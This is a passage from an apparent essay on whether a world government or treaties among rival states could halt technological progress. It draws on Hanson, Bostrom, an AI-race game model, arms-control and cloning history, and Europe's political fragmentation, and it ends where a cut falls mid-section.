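A world government might end technological development without meaning to. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether it would keep producing new things, as a biosphere or an open industry does, or become rigid, as an organism or an old firm does. His best example is software, where each change to a large program tends to tangle parts that used to be separate. Later changes then take more work, until the owners discard the program and write a new one. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

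Hanson also notes that industries with many firms innovate steadily, while those with only a handful innovate much less. Strict regulation coordinated across countries can also reduce innovation, and he blames it for the rising costs of nuclear power. If he is right, a single world regulator could have the same effects in every industry. Nobody would see what happens without a mistaken rule if all countries followed it.

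Hanson uses these analogies more to raise a question than to settle it, and they leave open whether the decay would be permanent. New programs replace old ones, and a study that Hanson cites found that premodern states grew more vulnerable with age. A decaying world government might likewise break up into rival states with strong reasons to start inventing again, in which case the pause in technology would last only as long as that government.

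Rule by machines might not prevent this decay. Error correction can keep a program exactly as it was, but the world around the program changes, and code gets tangled largely through attempts to keep up. A rigid government could slow its own decay by slowing everything else, which would give it a reason to halt technology even if it feared no rebels.

Hanson has since grown more worried about a world government that works well. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goal was to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at suppressing rivals, and might let humanity shrink comfortably towards extinction. If it instead had a long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not meet, it might "get us to the stars". On this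 view, whether a competent world government kept technology advancing would depend on its goals.

### Why an unopposed power might keep inventing

Many goals would give a single world authority a reason to keep improving technology. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental ones. He includes better technology among these, and repeats the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

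A single world authority would still have reason to develop technology if doing so helped it achieve its goals. For example, a machine that ruled the world and aimed to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have no competitors, but it could calculate more digits with faster computers, better power stations to run more of them, and spacecraft to fetch material for building them. A government that wanted its people to live as long as possible, or wanted there to be as many happy people as possible, would also have reason to develop technology.

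The argument is much weaker for a singleton with modest goals. Bostrom gives several reasons why even a superintelligent singleton might not develop a technology. The technology might be useless for the singleton's purposes, or take more resources than it was worth, particularly to a ruler who cared little about the distant future. Developing it might violate the singleton's values. The singleton might also doubt its own stability, and avoid technologies that could break it up or make a break-up more dangerous. Even an ambitious singleton might develop only what served its goal, and ignore capabilities that a divided world would have put to many uses.

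A world authority that stopped technology early would give up a great deal. *Superintelligence* defines the wise-singleton sustainability threshold as the level of capability at which a wise singleton (one that is patient and alert to existential risks) could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence is already sufficient. The matter and energy within reach could support at least 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives.

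The low threshold suggests that a singleton could advance slowly and still reach technological maturity. If its capabilities improved by only 0.1% a year, they would double about every 700 years. Anyone living under it might think it stagnant, but no rival would take advantage of the delay. However, the threshold describes what a wise singleton would be able to do, and a singleton could lack the wisdom or the desire to do it.

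A single authority could also save a lot of effort. Bostrom notes that arms races are costly even if they never lead to war, and a world government could spend that money on research whose results everybody shared. But some of the apparent waste is useful. If two rival teams try different approaches, each with an even chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. A world government that funded only the approach its experts preferred would have a 50% chance, unless the extra money improved the odds. It could fund both, but its experts might refuse to pay for an idea they thought hopeless, and the inventor would have no other government to ask.

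Bostrom's remedy is for a good singleton to maintain a variety of societies within it. Regions could set their own rules for research, people could move between them, and less successful regions could copy more successful ones. This variety might matter because, as Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, weak government may have been a big reason for the competition that made cultures adapt. But the regions would keep their freedom only as long as the central authority allowed it, so this arrangement could protect a singleton from stagnating by accident but not from a central decision to stop technology.

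### Permanent rulers and changing technology

Technology could keep advancing under a permanent world authority. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But it will readily change its methods when it learns something new. The machine that calculates pi would therefore keep the same goal forever while inventing better ways to pursue it. A human government could similarly make democratic elections and a ban on certain weapons permanent while leaving researchers otherwise free.

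Technology could also stop advancing without a permanent ruler. Successive world governments with quite different values might each renew a ban because each thought it sensible. If technology reached maturity, rule might become more stable, since no new inventions would upset it.

A world authority that stopped technology out of fear would probably do so selectively. It would suppress research that could arm its opponents or produce an AI it could not control, while improving its own surveillance. A general halt is most plausible under a satisfied authority, whose people are comfortable and whose goals require no further technology. A bureaucratic authority might halt technology more gradually by refusing or delaying one project after another, but a later reform could reverse this.

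An expansive authority would keep developing technology for as long as doing so brought it more of what it wanted. A curious one, which valued knowledge for its own sake, would stop only if it ran out of things to learn. Even a satisfied authority might have one reason to continue, because it could some day meet a more powerful alien civilisation. But Finnveden and colleagues cite models that put such a meeting probably billions of years away, so the threat would give it little reason to hurry.

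## Whether rivals can agree to hold a technology back

Rivals can stop a technology without a common ruler if each would rather go without it than race for it, and if each can detect cheating by the others. Game theory can show when the first condition is likely to hold. The best evidence on the second comes from governments' attempts to give up biological weapons, nuclear weapons and human cloning.

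### When self-interest favours a pause

Many critics of a ban on superintelligence say that each state does better to race no matter what its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that this stops being true once a state thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be bad enough. A simple game between two powers that fear a disaster gives a similar answer, but the paper's model also includes how much the winner gains and how much racing improves a state's chances of winning.

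In the model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its work safe, and one of them eventually develops superintelligence. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if *W* is 1 and does as well as the winner if *W* is 0. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −*C*, so *C* = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if it paused.

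Racing also makes a state more likely to win. When both states make the same choice, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. Racing while the rival pauses adds 0.15 to Δ. Two equal states each have a 50% chance if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2, because a small lead matters less when uncertainty is greater.

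If two equal states, A and B, both pause when *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3, each gets 0.5 on average. If A races while B pauses, A gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33, so A does better by pausing too. But if B races, A gets about −0.19 by pausing and −0.03 by racing. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, so a treaty would hold without an enforcer if each trusted the other to keep it.

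For equal states, pausing together is stable when *C* is at least *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1. A state will pause even if its rival races when *C* is at least 0.85*W*(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.3 − 1. These formulas give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pausing together is stable above *C* = | Pausing alone is worthwhile above *C* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
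| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.59, and both pause without any agreement if it is above 8.86. Between those values, they need to trust each other to pause. A smaller prize for the winner and more uncertainty both make restraint easier. Uncertainty has an especially large effect on whether a state would pause alone.

Suppose instead that the states are unequal, and one would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* and σ as in the first row. If *C* is between about 0.97 and 3.66, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A treaty between two such states would mainly have to restrain the weaker one.

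### A delay or a permanent ban

The moratorium in this model only delays superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still develops it eventually, without any risk. The model is therefore of little use for understanding relinquishment, in which nobody ever develops the technology.

A permanent ban would be harder to keep, because a state that broke it would have no competitor. Suppose each state values the present balance of power at 0.5, the same as a joint pause in the example above, and a state that cheats alone is sure to build the machine. Cheating is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so the ban is stable only if *C* is above 2.33 instead of 1.59. A state less content with the present balance would have to fear the machine even more to keep the ban.

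The assumption that a pause removes all danger also favours the moratorium. If a 10% risk remained after years of safety research, a state that paused would lose much of its speed and gain little. Roussel and colleagues mention other simplifications: there are only two states, they choose only once, and the race ends when one wins, although the loser might go on to build a dangerous machine of its own. They expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more states. They also say that self-interest may not be enough to make one feasible, because states might be unable to verify compliance.

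Governments act on their own estimates of *C*, and the authors argue that these are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which over 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the same year. But signing a declaration requires little of a government. The thresholds also depend on how much a state expects to gain by winning, and governments that take superintelligence more seriously may raise their estimates of the gain as well as the danger. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns against building superintelligence, so their reading of public opinion deserves scrutiny, though their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra.

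### Germ weapons and a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile, though it continued research on defences. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. No treaty required Nixon to give it up. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

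The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, shortly after deciding to build a new generation of germ weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. He relies largely on what former weapons scientists revealed, because Russia still keeps the documents secret. The programme ran for more than twenty years and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a network of five military facilities and nearly fifty other institutes and factories, many of them apparently civilian. Western governments learned the programme's full size only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had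 broken the treaty.

Zilinskas traces the decision partly to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who feared Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West's. Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that the leadership would pay for weapons much more readily than for medicines. Soviet planners also saw possible military uses, such as spreading contagious diseases to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war.

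Distrust gave the Soviet Union another reason to continue its biological weapons programme. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The security services told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme had simply moved into universities and private companies. The United States had helped to create this suspicion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the American government ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret germ weapons programme.

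The case resembles what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, because the state that was ahead in biology held back and the one that was behind raced. But the United States suffered no obvious military harm from abstaining for two decades while its main rival built the world's largest germ weapons programme. American nuclear weapons could already deter an attack. Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry likewise argued that their country's growing nuclear strength made germ weapons unnecessary. American restraint is therefore weak evidence that a great power would give up a decisive technology. There is much stronger evidence that a great power can break an uninspected treaty for years without being caught, since the Soviet Union did so.

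The convention still has no inspectors. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its proposals for a 2027 review conference. The proposals were due to cover compliance and verification. In December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same group that the treaty provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also credited the treaty with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than fifty years. Both statements can be true, since most states may have had little interest in germ weapons to begin with.

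### Nuclear weapons, which plainly were useful

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because nobody could call them useless after 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of uranium and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and give up its veto over punishments. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that researchers have drawn for AI, one of which is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

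Later agreements required less. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, partly because of public alarm about radioactive fallout and partly because of the Cuban missile crisis the year before. Each side could detect such explosions from a distance, so neither had to admit inspectors. Underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, stayed legal. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. No country has announced an atmospheric test since 1980.

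The 1963 treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race, because the superpowers kept testing new warheads underground. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never come into force, because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions anyway, and between 1999 and the end of 2025 only North Korea announced any. By the late 1990s the established nuclear powers had decades of test data and powerful computer simulations, so they gave up much less by ending explosive tests than they would have in 1963.

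The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, covers far more countries. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this combination of legal promises and technical inspection among the strongest precedents for governing AI.

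Nine states have nuclear weapons today (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025). The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. This history is the best evidence that states can forgo a very valuable weapon.

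However, many of the states that abstained had a substitute. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so a bomb of their own would have added less to their security. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to end their programmes. These states held back in a system dominated by two heavily armed superpowers, neither of which gave up the bomb. The record is therefore better evidence about whether leading powers can restrain other states than about whether they can restrain each other.

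Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have helped, but they have not been reliable. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later. Detection alone was not enough in that case, because North Korea's neighbours knew what it was doing but could not stop it without consequences they were unwilling to accept.

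The treaty has also lost some of its diplomatic support. Its 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022 over other regional issues (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found that disputes continued over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty remains in force, and its inspections do not depend on a successful conference. In more than half a century, it has done far more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons than to reverse it.

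### Cloning people and editing their descendants

In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce human babies. Governments could not agree on a binding world treaty, partly because some also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research, so the UN adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. No international inspectors check for violations. The main deterrents are national laws, medical licensing and the likely disgust of colleagues. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child in the thirty years since Dolly.

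Rivals have left human cloning alone for a long time, but it offers them very little. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and doctors could not ethically risk so many failures with human pregnancies. Even a successful clone would start life as a baby, so a government that wanted a copy of its best general would have to wait decades, and the clone might not become a general at all.

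Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, might be worth more. It could prevent some genetic diseases, and a government might hope to make its future citizens healthier or cleverer. A 1997 European convention forbids it in the countries that have ratified the treaty, and many other countries have their own bans. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

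The court's decision counts against the view that a rising power will seize any advantage its rivals forgo. China had a lead in a potentially important technology, and it punished the man responsible. But few politicians would risk a scandal for an advantage so distant and uncertain. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and a country that learned to edit them safely would still wait a generation for the results.

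Enforcement also depended on He's own announcement. A more discreet clinic could have edited embryos without attracting the same attention, so the number of known cases is a minimum. The restraint may also weaken as the methods improve. In 2025 several American start-ups were openly raising money to study embryo editing, although the United States did not allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

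In the mid-1970s, biologists also suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then resumed under guidelines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that these guidelines prohibited certain especially dangerous experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In the same decade, Soviet weapons scientists set out to apply genetic engineering to the germs that cause plague and smallpox. A professional norm could restrain scientists who wanted the respect of their colleagues abroad, but it did little to restrain those working in secret for a government that wanted the results.

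### Counting technologies that people did not pursue

People have held back many technologies besides the weapons covered by famous treaties. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases where an actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. This definition excludes most useless inventions. It also excludes states that hold back because they fear for their own survival, which is the motive that matters in Roussel and colleagues' model.

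AI Impacts has investigated three cases in detail: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have nevertheless prevented much of the research that would show whether it is safe. Several countries also restrict nuclear power, although *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that they lose billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result.

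Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks social norms explain much of this restraint, especially when regulators back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might lose its standing with doctors and perhaps go out of business. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

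Restraint can also reinforce itself. Technologies usually get cheaper as builders produce more of them. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new nuclear plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further construction. Bostrom's completion conjecture rests partly on the idea that a neglected technology tends to become easier to develop. Nuclear power is an exception, since it became more expensive in several countries while science in general advanced.

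Korzekwa's own biggest doubt is who would have gained. Cooling the planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them all for it. Cleaner air from nuclear power would save many lives without enriching the power company. An actor that cannot capture the benefit of a technology may not be much tempted by it, even if the total benefit is large. Large countries would still gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from geoengineering, by the group's estimate, which is a real temptation but far smaller than the headline figure.

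No country that abstained in these three cases risked defeat by a neighbour. Italy could ban nuclear power and still import electricity from France, which relied on it. The cases are good evidence that people don't always build whatever is profitable, but much weaker evidence about technologies that would give a rival power over those who abstained. AI also offers quicker rewards than nuclear power. A comment on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year, and may recover its costs a few years later.

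Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. His published examples include "death dust", a radioactive weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and plans by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons that states built, while records of the unbuilt ones survive only in archives. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when its developers gave it up because of a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between departments.

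One objection is that many of these technologies were poor ones. Nobody needed a bomb as large as Teller's when several smaller ones could destroy the same cities. Maas says that drivers around 1900 came to prefer petrol cars partly because they seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further than electric ones. He accepts that motives are often hard to separate, and that cost or apparent impracticality explains some of the cases. We therefore cannot infer from a list of 160 candidates how often people have resisted a technology they badly wanted.

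Secrecy makes restraint look more common than it is. Before 1989, an outside researcher could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up germ weapons, though it was secretly developing them. Some cases on today's lists could be wrong too. Such errors are most likely for small, easily hidden projects, and much less likely for a technology that needs a reactor or a large factory.

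Maas doubts that AI will be easy to restrain. Past projects were easier to abandon when they took many years to produce anything profitable, or when a single institution controlled them. Many organisations develop AI, and they can sell each improvement as they make it. But a project can also end for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness, such as a change of government or a rival department's ambitions, so a state may not pursue a technology even when it has a clear military incentive to do so.

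### Whether an enforced treaty is a singleton

People sometimes say that only a singleton or a catastrophe can stop technology. No evidence could refute this claim if every successful treaty counted as a singleton. Bostrom's definition makes that reading tempting, because he allows that a moral code that everyone follows and enforces could be a singleton. Failed treaties would then support the claim, and successful ones could not count against it because their members would no longer be considered rivals.

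But Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton only if it coordinates the behaviour of world society, which a ban on germ weapons does not do. Two countries can both obey the ban while they fight over a border, tax each other's goods and build missiles.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lacks both of the powers in Bostrom's definition. It gives nobody control over taxes or territory, and even the IAEA depends on contributions from its members. Its institutions also cannot defeat every threat to their own existence. North Korea left the treaty, and nobody could force the United States or Russia to stay. This weakness is common in arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined the exit terms of eight international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, germ weapons and the ozone layer. The terms mainly covered withdrawal by individual states, and none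 set conditions for ending the whole agreement. In 2002, the United States used a right of withdrawal to leave a treaty limiting missile defences.

A better test is what would happen if the strongest member refused to comply. If a central authority could defeat that member, the world would have a singleton, and the treaty would be one of that authority's laws. If the other members could only impose sanctions, threaten war or resume the forbidden work themselves, power would still be divided. An agreement that held for a very long time while power was divided in this way would be a true counterexample to the claim that rivals cannot stop a technology.

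An agreement to hold AI back could be quite intrusive without becoming a world government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on large amounts of computing and also on some AI research, because better methods can produce a more capable system from the same hardware. The agreement would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and into ways of making chips that inspectors could not track. Its members might later extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as AI modelled closely on the brain. Inspectors would have a say over laboratories and factories in the most powerful countries, but those countries would keep control of their armies, budgets and borders.

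A treaty can stop one technology without creating a singleton, but each addition to its scope or means of enforcement brings it closer to one. Inspectors who could enter any laboratory would discover military secrets unrelated to AI. If they also commanded forces that no state could resist, their limited mandate would protect the member states only as long as the inspectors chose to respect it.

### From one ban to a general halt

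Rivals can accept a ban on one technology much more easily than a halt to all technological development, because they can keep everything else. The United States could give up germ weapons more safely because it had nuclear weapons, and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because it had a powerful ally. A state that agreed to stop developing technology altogether could not compensate for one restriction by improving something else, and would have to rely on the agreement for far more of its security.

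States have also demanded technology in return for restraint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Biological Weapons Convention promises cooperation in peaceful biology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, some members of the biological convention still want easier access to biological materials and expertise, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers that might help someone build a weapon. Negotiators of a general halt to invention could offer existing technology in return, but not new inventions, because the agreement would prevent them.

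Even if every ban in this history had succeeded, most technology would have kept advancing. Biologists learned to sequence whole genomes while germ weapons were illegal, and physicists built better reactors and lasers under the test bans. Some of that work made the bans harder to keep. For example, a country that could not have edited an embryo in 1997 may be able to do so today with cheap laboratory tools.

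## Divided and united states in the history of invention

Milner and Solstad found that technology spread faster when world power was more evenly divided, but they could only compare one multipolar world with another. Historians can go further back and compare Europe, which has had many rival states since the western Roman Empire fell, with China, where one government ruled most of the people for long periods. By the eighteenth century Europeans had better guns and ocean-going ships than China, and soon afterwards better machinery. Many historians credit Europe's division, though they disagree about how it helped. Some divided regions also invented much less than China did in its best centuries.

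### Hume's small states

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1742 that "divisions into small states are favourable to learning". He thought a large state gave too much power to both rulers and reputations. In a great empire like China, he wrote, the authority of one teacher, such as Confucius, could spread everywhere, and nobody dared resist it. In his view, neighbouring nations that traded with each other were too jealous to accept a foreign idea without examining it closely. The French favoured Descartes's physics, for example, until critics in other countries exposed its weaknesses.

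In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) pairs Hume's argument with one by Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1784 that no European state could "pause or slacken" in its internal development without losing power and influence to the others. Kant's argument is an early version of the no-stopping claim, and it depends on states fearing each other. Hume's argument could also hold among friendly states, because it requires only critics whom no single authority can silence.

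Eric Jones revived the idea in *The European Miracle* (1981), which called Europe's arrangement a "states system". In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr lists war, protectionism and failures to coordinate as its costs. He thinks most scholars now agree that the benefits were larger, but only "in the very long run". A divided continent might therefore have advanced more slowly than a united one for generations before overtaking it.

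The historian Walter Scheidel makes the most ambitious version of the case in *Escape from Rome* (2019). According to *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama, 2021), he argues that a competitive, fragmented state system was necessary for western Europe's economic rise. After Rome fell, its tax system gradually disappeared. European rulers were too weak to command their nobles and had to bargain with them, which eventually led to representative institutions. China's rulers, by contrast, could restore a land tax after each collapse and use it to rebuild an empire.

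Divided regions that stagnated do not refute Scheidel's thesis, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. Only a united empire that industrialised without help from a divided Europe would refute it. None did, but industrialisation began only once before other countries copied it, and one case is very little evidence for what was necessary.

### Inventors who could leave

Mokyr points out that every invention is in some sense an act of disrespect, because it implies that the inventor's parents and teachers were doing things badly. Rulers and priests felt less threatened by merchants than by inventors, so some conservative societies excelled at trade while making little progress in technology. In one old story, a man offered the Roman emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass. Tiberius checked that nobody else knew the secret, then had the man executed to protect the profits of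 the imperial glassworks.

In a divided Europe, the inventor could have tried another ruler. After the Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish, a printer in the Dutch Republic brought out his last great book in 1638. Mokyr thinks this ability to move, or to send a manuscript abroad, made it almost impossible for rulers and churches to suppress new ideas. He measured how much a sample of creative people moved and found that it varied between countries and periods. Such figures are hard to interpret because famous people receive more invitations, and because just being able to leave may protect someone who stays.

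Mokyr later developed the argument in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). According to a review of the book in Times Higher Education, division also helped because courts competed to host and fund the best thinkers. Scholars had to publish to earn the reputation that attracted offers, so ideas spread instead of remaining secret. Having several patrons also protected projects that one of them disliked. The king of Portugal refused to fund Columbus, but the Spanish monarchs agreed in 1492 after he spent years persuading them.

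Independent universities or provinces within one state could also provide both of these benefits, so neither requires war or even separate countries. Europe's exiles and court scholars are therefore better evidence for the value of many independent sources of support than for the value of many armed powers.

Political division was also not enough. Europe's success depended on combining "political fragmentation with cultural unity", as Mokyr put it (quoted in Econlib's *Ideas and Economic Growth*). Educated Europeans could read each other's Latin, and an idea banned in one state could find readers in the next.

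But a common culture could also have made it easier to suppress ideas everywhere. In a passage quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), Mokyr writes that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new knowledge. If he is right, rival states with the same orthodoxy might have stopped the same research without a common government.

Hodgson (2021), in *Culture and institutions*, objects that Mokyr's explanation relies too much on too few extraordinary people. Hume saw a similar difficulty. He notes, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022), that there will be booksellers wherever people buy books, but there may be readers without any authors. Trade depends on what millions of people want, while science may depend on a few hundred who could easily have done something else.

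### When war improves weapons

War can push rival states to advance technology, but Hoffman (2012) argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans improved gunpowder weapons more than anyone else. The states of eighteenth-century India fought each other almost constantly and quickly adopted new weapons, but most of these came from Europe.

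Hoffman models war as a tournament between two rulers. The winner gets a prize *P*, which may be territory, trade or glory, and the loser gets nothing. Each ruler who fights pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses how many resources *z* to spend, and each unit has a political cost *c*, such as the risk of a tax revolt. His chance of winning equals his share of total spending. Ruler 1's expected gain is therefore *P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*.

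If ruler 1 has the lower political cost, both rulers fight only when *P* is at least *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)². If they fight, their total spending is *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The chance of war depends on the ratio of their political costs, while their spending depends on the sum. The table shows results for a prize of 20 and a fixed cost of 1.

| Political costs of the two rulers | Smallest prize that leads to war | Outcome when *P* = 20 | Total spending |
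|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | War | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 4 | War | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 25 | The weaker ruler stays out | 0 |

India resembles the second row. Its rulers were evenly matched, so they fought, but local elites kept control of much of the revenue. Disputes over succession also made conquest less valuable, since a victor might not live to benefit from it. Hoffman thinks the Indian states therefore fought many small wars and learned little from them.

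In his model, armies improve their weapons by using them. Each unit of spending is one random draw from the possible improvements, and everyone adopts the best one found. If improvements of every size up to some limit are equally likely, the best of ten draws reaches 91% of the limit on average, and the best of two reaches 67%. If rulers spend ten units in each of five reigns, they reach 98% of the limit on average, nearly all of it in the first reign. Rivals will eventually run out of improvements to any technology unless new knowledge keeps raising the limit.

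Hoffman's model requires four conditions for sustained progress in gunpowder weapons:

- Rulers must keep going to war.
- They must spend heavily on it.
- They must use mainly gunpowder weapons, because an older technology has little left to improve.
- They must be able to copy the latest advances at low cost.

He finds that only western Europe met all four throughout the early modern period. China was at war with foreign enemies for 56% of the years from 1500 to 1799, slightly more than France or England, but without wars against nomads the figure falls to 3%. Muskets and cannon were of little use against horsemen who had no cities to besiege and could ride off into the steppe, so China relied on mounted archers. It also raised much less money. In 1776 the central government collected about 7 grams of silver per person, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England.

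European weapons improved unusually fast. Hoffman estimates that the firepower of English warships, relative to their size and crews, grew by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680, while productivity in most of the economy grew by 0.1% a year or less. The effective firing rate of a French infantryman rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750.

The evidence is weakest on political cost, which nobody can observe directly. Hoffman infers it mainly from taxes, but he accepts that low taxes could also mean rulers were fighting for a smaller prize. He also built the model with Europe in mind, so its fit to Europe is less impressive than its ability to explain why India lagged.

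Fighting seems to have become less important to military innovation as research improved. The main European powers were at war 71% of the time on average in the second half of the sixteenth century, but 23% in the second half of the nineteenth, when weapons were changing much faster. Hoffman says that extending the model to allow for deliberate research can account for this armed peace. Rivals can therefore advance technology by preparing for war, even if they never fight.

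### Why Europe stayed divided

Europe's inventiveness might have kept it divided, if better forts and guns helped small states survive. The thesis would then have cause and effect reversed. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested whether geography alone could have produced the division in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023).

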